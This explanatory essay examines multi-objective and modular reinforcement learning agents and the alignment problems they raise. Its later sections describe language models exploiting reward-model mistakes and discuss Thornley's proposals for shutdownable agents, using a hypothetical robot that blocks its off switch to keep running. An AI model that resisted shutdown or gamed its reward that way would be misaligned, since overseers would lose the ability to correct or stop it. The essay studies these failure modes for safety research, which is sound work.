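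Halfway through each of 50 runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single learners let them drift with no clear recovery. The researchers had tuned the discount factor for the single learner and used the same value for the modules, so that choice did not favour the modules.

The same team's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments. The modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. The team credits the agents' built-in exploration and more efficient representations.

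### Different rewards, different results

In the 2022 experiment, the two kinds of agent were not pursuing quite the same objective. Let d₁ to d₄ be the distances of the four levels from their targets. The single learner earned a reward for reducing

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while each module earned a reward for reducing its own d², so that together they reduced d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄².

This difference matters most when one level is stuck. Suppose every level is off by 1. Correcting one of them lowers the single learner's measure from 2 to 1.73, for a reward of 0.27. Now suppose the fourth level is stuck at 20, 15 above its target, while the others are still off by 1. Correcting one of those lowers the measure from about 225.007 to 225.004, for a reward of about 0.002. The module for that need would get a reward of 1 in both cases.

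Under the paper's formula, fixing one level therefore cut the single learner's reward for managing the others by a factor of about 120. That alone could explain why it failed to recover, even if the number of learners made no difference. A fairer comparison would use a single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of squares, because a term that never changes would not affect that reward. The same objection applies to the follow-up's results if its agents' rewards differed in the same way.

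A single reward based on squared deviations can balance several needs. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk around and eat two kinds of food, each supplying a different nutrient. The animal controlled eight joints and died if its level of either nutrient strayed too far from the target. Its reward was the reduction in the sum of the two squared deviations, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. It reproduced long-term feeding patterns seen in real animals, and weighting the nutrients differently changed the pattern. The study did not test a modular animal, so it shows only that one reward can be enough for this kind of task.

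Having several learners may also help an agent adapt even when they all share one goal. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) combined five learners that used different algorithms but received the same reward. The agent gave more weight to whichever learners had recently made smaller prediction errors. Jang and Kim tested it on 26 Atari games, changing the objective or the chance of a random action every 200,000 steps. The combined agent won 50.5% of the comparisons, while Rainbow, a strong single learner, won just over 10%.

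Jang and Kim also discuss a drawback of such groups called the curse of diversity. Each learner generates only a small share of the group's experience and may learn poorly from the others' experience. Their agent therefore assigns each experience mainly to the learners that predict it best. The modules in Dulberg's experiment also learned from shared experience, but there the sharing seems to have helped. Nobody has shown how much of that benefit came from having four goals rather than four learners.

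### When the modules' estimates don't add up

Dulberg's modules compete while they learn, but the agent scores each move by adding up their estimates. No module can veto a move, so the agent's successes don't show that an agent whose modules had vetoes would adapt well.

The sum can also be wrong. Each module uses Q-learning, which estimates the return from a move on the assumption that the module will choose every later move as well. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, show what can happen in a task with two steps and two kinds of juice that matter equally. The following amounts reproduce their totals:

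| First move | Second move | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Up | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left | Down | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right | Up | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Right | Down | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to move right and then up, which gives an average of 4.5. After a left move, the first module estimates 7, assuming the agent then moves up, and the second estimates 3, assuming it moves down, so their average is 5. After a right move, their estimates are 2 and 8, which also average 5. The agent rates the two first moves equally because each average combines estimates for two different second moves, and the agent can make only one of them.

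Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already identified the problem and a solution. If each module learns with Sarsa, a rule that bases its estimates on the moves the whole agent actually makes, the summed estimates lead to the best overall policy. In the juice task, the modules would learn values of 7 and 0 for going left, and 1 and 8 for going right.

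The solution works less well when priorities change. Mahajan and Seymour simulated an agent that sometimes needed one juice and sometimes the other. With Sarsa, the agent's estimate for the first juice got worse while it pursued the second, because the estimate depended on what the agent was currently doing. Modules that learn by Q-learning avoid this interference, but the sum of their estimates may favor the wrong choice.

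Mahajan and Seymour's own method penalises the agent for departing from a default policy and replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smoother function. The modules' values then combine exactly if the agent's overall reward is also a smooth maximum of the separate rewards. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that maximising this reward is a different goal from maximising a weighted sum, and that it can describe people poorly when they are trying to maximise a weighted sum.

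Dulberg's experiment was a weak test of these problems. Its discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and mistaken assumptions about distant moves could do little harm.

### When the objective leaves something out

An agent may adapt well to a changing world and still pursue the wrong goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them.

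Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only the first two. With illustrative starting values, and no attribute able to fall below zero, the system might go through these stages:

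| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because the system corrects an early imbalance. After that, every improvement in the proxy makes them worse off.

In this example the floor at zero limits the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor the harm can be arbitrarily large if the person can't maintain any given level of utility while some attribute rises or falls without limit. Suppose that producing p units of quantity lowers quality by p² units, and the person values both equally. Total utility is p − p², which is −90 at 10 units and −9,900 at 100, and a robot told to maximise quantity will keep going. If each unit of quantity lowered quality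 by exactly one unit, total utility would stay at 0 however much the robot produced, and the condition would fail.

The theorem holds because each level of utility is compatible with proxy scores only up to some maximum. If an omitted attribute can still fall a little further, the robot can use the resources this frees to raise the proxy score above that maximum, at which point the person's utility must be below the given level. The argument works for any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the proxy at regular intervals or by letting it refer to the full state of the world.

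Splitting the proxy into sub-utilities doesn't solve the problem if they all omit the same attribute. Sub-utilities for ad revenue and engagement, each with a veto, would both allow the system to sacrifice well-being. Adding sub-utilities with vetoes for diversity and well-being would protect those attributes, but the system could never leave its starting point, because every gain in one attribute requires a loss in another, so the designers' utility would stay at 16.

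A single weighted sum that covers all four attributes does better here, even with bad weights. If the system counts ad revenue and engagement three times as heavily as it should, it ends at about 6.7 for each of them and 2.2 for each of the other two, which gives the designers a utility of 17.9. Covering everything that matters can therefore be more important than keeping the parts of the objective separate. Vetoes protect better when the designers know the starting point is good but have little idea of the right weights.

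### When the objective rewards the wrong thing

An objective can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small mistake of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour. Suppose a program manages the savings of someone who values money only for buying holidays. A holiday is worth 100, but saving for the next one takes about 1,000 days, so taking holidays brings an average of 0.1 a day. Now suppose the objective mistakenly gives the program 5 for every day it holds enough money for a holiday. That is only a twentieth of a holiday's value, but the program will never spend the money, because holding it brings more per day than taking holidays.

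Averaging several objectives may not fix this. If nine of ten utility functions are correct and one contains the mistake, the average still assigns holding the money a value of 0.5 a day, five times that of taking holidays. A majority vote would override the faulty function. So would a rule that ranks each plan by the lowest value any function gives it, because the nine correct functions give hoarding a value of 0.

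Developers have tried such rules on reward models, which are networks trained on people's comparisons to score a language model's responses. A language model that trains too hard against one reward model learns to exploit its mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues scored each response with several reward models, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They checked the results with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. The rules almost eliminated this exploitation when the language model wrote many responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced it, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original language model.

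The same year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found a limit to this approach. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially if the models differed from the first stage of training and not just the last. But some mistakes, such as scoring answers formatted as lists too highly, remained because all the models in the group made them.

Using several reward models gives much less protection when they share mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating some kind of bad answer, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If the mistake comes from data they all share, that chance could be close to 10%. These experiments also combined several estimates of one goal, so they are stronger evidence for using a cautious rule when a goal is uncertain than for giving an agent several goals that really conflict.

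### One good value among many

Some supporters of shard theory think an AI with many values would be safer than one with a single value. They argue that an agent with more interests is more likely to have at least one that favours people, and that getting part of an agent's motivation right should be easier than getting all of it right.

Critics reply that a thousand goals that have nothing to do with people are as dangerous as one. Even if one of the goals does favour people, people may get only a tiny share of what the future could offer. That goal might also be a distorted version of what people want, in which case giving it more influence could make things worse.

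Which side is right depends largely on the rule for combining sub-utilities. Suppose a thousand sub-utilities have equal power, and each is proportional to the resources it gets. Maximising a weighted sum gives everything to the one that uses resources most efficiently, which probably won't be the one that favours people. Maximising the product, as in Nash's bargaining solution, gives each a thousandth of the resources. If each has a veto, the one that favours people can block any change that harms them, provided people are already doing reasonably well and the other sub-utilities can't remove the veto. Supporters of the many-valued picture rarely say which rule a trained AI would follow, and the safety argument can't be assessed without knowing the rule.

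### Deadlock

An agent with competing parts can fail without anyone attacking it. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with two modules. The agent can achieve the first module's goal for a reward of r₁, achieve the second's for r₂, or wait. Achieving either goal ends the task. Each module's estimate of the value of waiting assumes that the agent will achieve that module's goal at the next step, so the summed value of waiting is γr₁ + γr₂, where γ is the discount factor. If both rewards equal 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and achieving either goal is worth 1, so the agent waits at every step and never achieves either goal.

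This happens whenever γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The agent resembles the donkey that starves because it can't choose between equally good options of food and water, except that the agent gets stuck even if one reward is somewhat larger. With rewards of 3 and 2, for example, it waits whenever γ is above 0.6. Laroche and colleagues add that random moves don't solve the problem. The agent may also wander among many states that all have this property, without achieving anything.

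The cause is the same as in the juice task, since each module estimates the value of actions as if it will soon be in control. Laroche and colleagues prove that the agent can't get stuck if no module ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. Scheduling tasks can meet this condition because work on one job doesn't undo another, but navigation tasks can't, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

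The agent also avoids deadlock if the modules estimate what will happen under random behaviour, but then it plans poorly for the long term. If they estimate what will happen under the agent's actual policy, they estimate the right quantity, but their estimates may never stabilise. In a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, modules of the original kind became very unstable once the researchers added some noise, while modules that used the agent's actual policy scored about as well and coped with the noise. Laroche and colleagues prove that if these modules all see the full state and use Sarsa, the agent learns exactly as a single learner would from the summed reward, so avoiding deadlock this way removes the difference between the two designs.

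### Capture by one part

One part can also dominate the agent's choices. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) trained a simulated bunny with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The food module received a reward of 1 for finding food, and the wolf module received a penalty of 1 for meeting the wolf, with smaller rewards and penalties of 0.1 at other times. The bunny acted on the sum of the modules' estimates. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten made the bunny perform worse.

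The change affected only the wolf module's share of the total and left its preferences the same. Programmers who write modules separately could cause this by accident, and a module that could change its own scale could gain control.

Simpkins and Isbell solved the problem by adding an arbitrator that learns which module to put in charge in each situation. It ignores the size of the modules' estimates, so multiplying them by ten makes no difference. It chooses the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module when the wolf is far away. But the arbitrator learns from its own reward, which is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for an uneventful step and 0 for meeting the wolf. The researchers therefore protected the bunny from capture by using a single objective to choose among the competing ones. They also used that objective to score the bunnies, which gave the arbitrator an advantage over the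 summed modules.

Vetoes prevent this kind of capture, since a veto has no scale to inflate. But Wentworth and Lorell argue that committee members with vetoes may have reason to merge, because contracts could recover gains that the vetoes block. The safety member's absolute veto might then become a large but finite penalty, which enough gains elsewhere could outweigh. *Selection processes for subagents* raises a related doubt about AI systems that acquire human values as a market of competing parts. If those parts became more intelligent and better at negotiating, their agreement might not preserve the values people wanted the system to have.

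### An agent with no preference about shutdown

An AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes keeping AI systems under control by deliberately leaving a gap in their preferences. The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. A delivery robot trained this way would prefer delivering 20 parcels by evening to delivering 18 by evening. It would have no preference between either of these and delivering 10 parcels before someone shuts it down at noon, and adding a few parcels to one of the outcomes would not change that.

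The gap alone isn't enough once risk is involved. Suppose the robot can spend part of the morning blocking its off switch:

| Plan | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 8 | 18 | 95% |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels blocks the switch, because blocking it raises that number from 15 to 17.5. Suppose we instead describe the gap with a set of utility functions that all count parcels but add different bonuses or penalties for running until evening. Some of these functions favour blocking the switch, and those with a large enough penalty oppose it, so the robot has no preference between the plans and might choose either.

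Thornley adds conditions and proves that, together with the gap, they make the agent ignore how likely each running time is. The robot compares plans by what they achieve if it stops at noon and if it runs until evening. If it blocks the switch, it delivers two fewer parcels in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. It still works hard, because delivering more parcels is better no matter when it stops.

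This agent can rank the two plans with a single score, for instance by averaging the two columns of parcels. But that score isn't an expected utility, because it doesn't depend on the real chance of shutdown.

One objection is that the agent avoids blocking the switch only because doing so has a downside. If removing the switch made room for another parcel, so that the robot could deliver 11 by noon or 21 by evening, it would remove the switch. It is trying neither to keep itself running nor to stay controllable. Designers would have to make sure that interfering with the switch always has a downside for the agent, or give it a separate and overriding reason to leave the switch in place.

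Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make the agent less useful. Suppose one plan delivers 10 parcels by noon and 20 by evening, while another delivers none by noon and 25 by evening. If there is a 99% chance that the robot will run until evening, the first plan delivers 19.9 parcels on average and the second delivers 24.75. But a robot that gives equal weight to stopping at noon and running until evening scores the first plan at 15 and the second at 12.5, so it picks the first. Designers could choose weights closer to the real chances, but they would have to set them in advance, and the weights would be wrong whenever the chances changed.

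The agent also has to acquire and keep these preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where they could choose between a shorter and a longer run. The reward depended on the share of available coins an agent collected, and it shrank if the agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose between the lengths more or less at random and to collect coins well in both.

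The proposal predicts that pattern, but the agents were tiny and the reward directly encouraged random choices. A more capable system might learn to vary its choices during training while still having a preference about shutdown. Or it might lack that preference at first and acquire it later, when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent with these preferences would do, but only experiments on more capable systems can show whether training can reliably produce such an agent.
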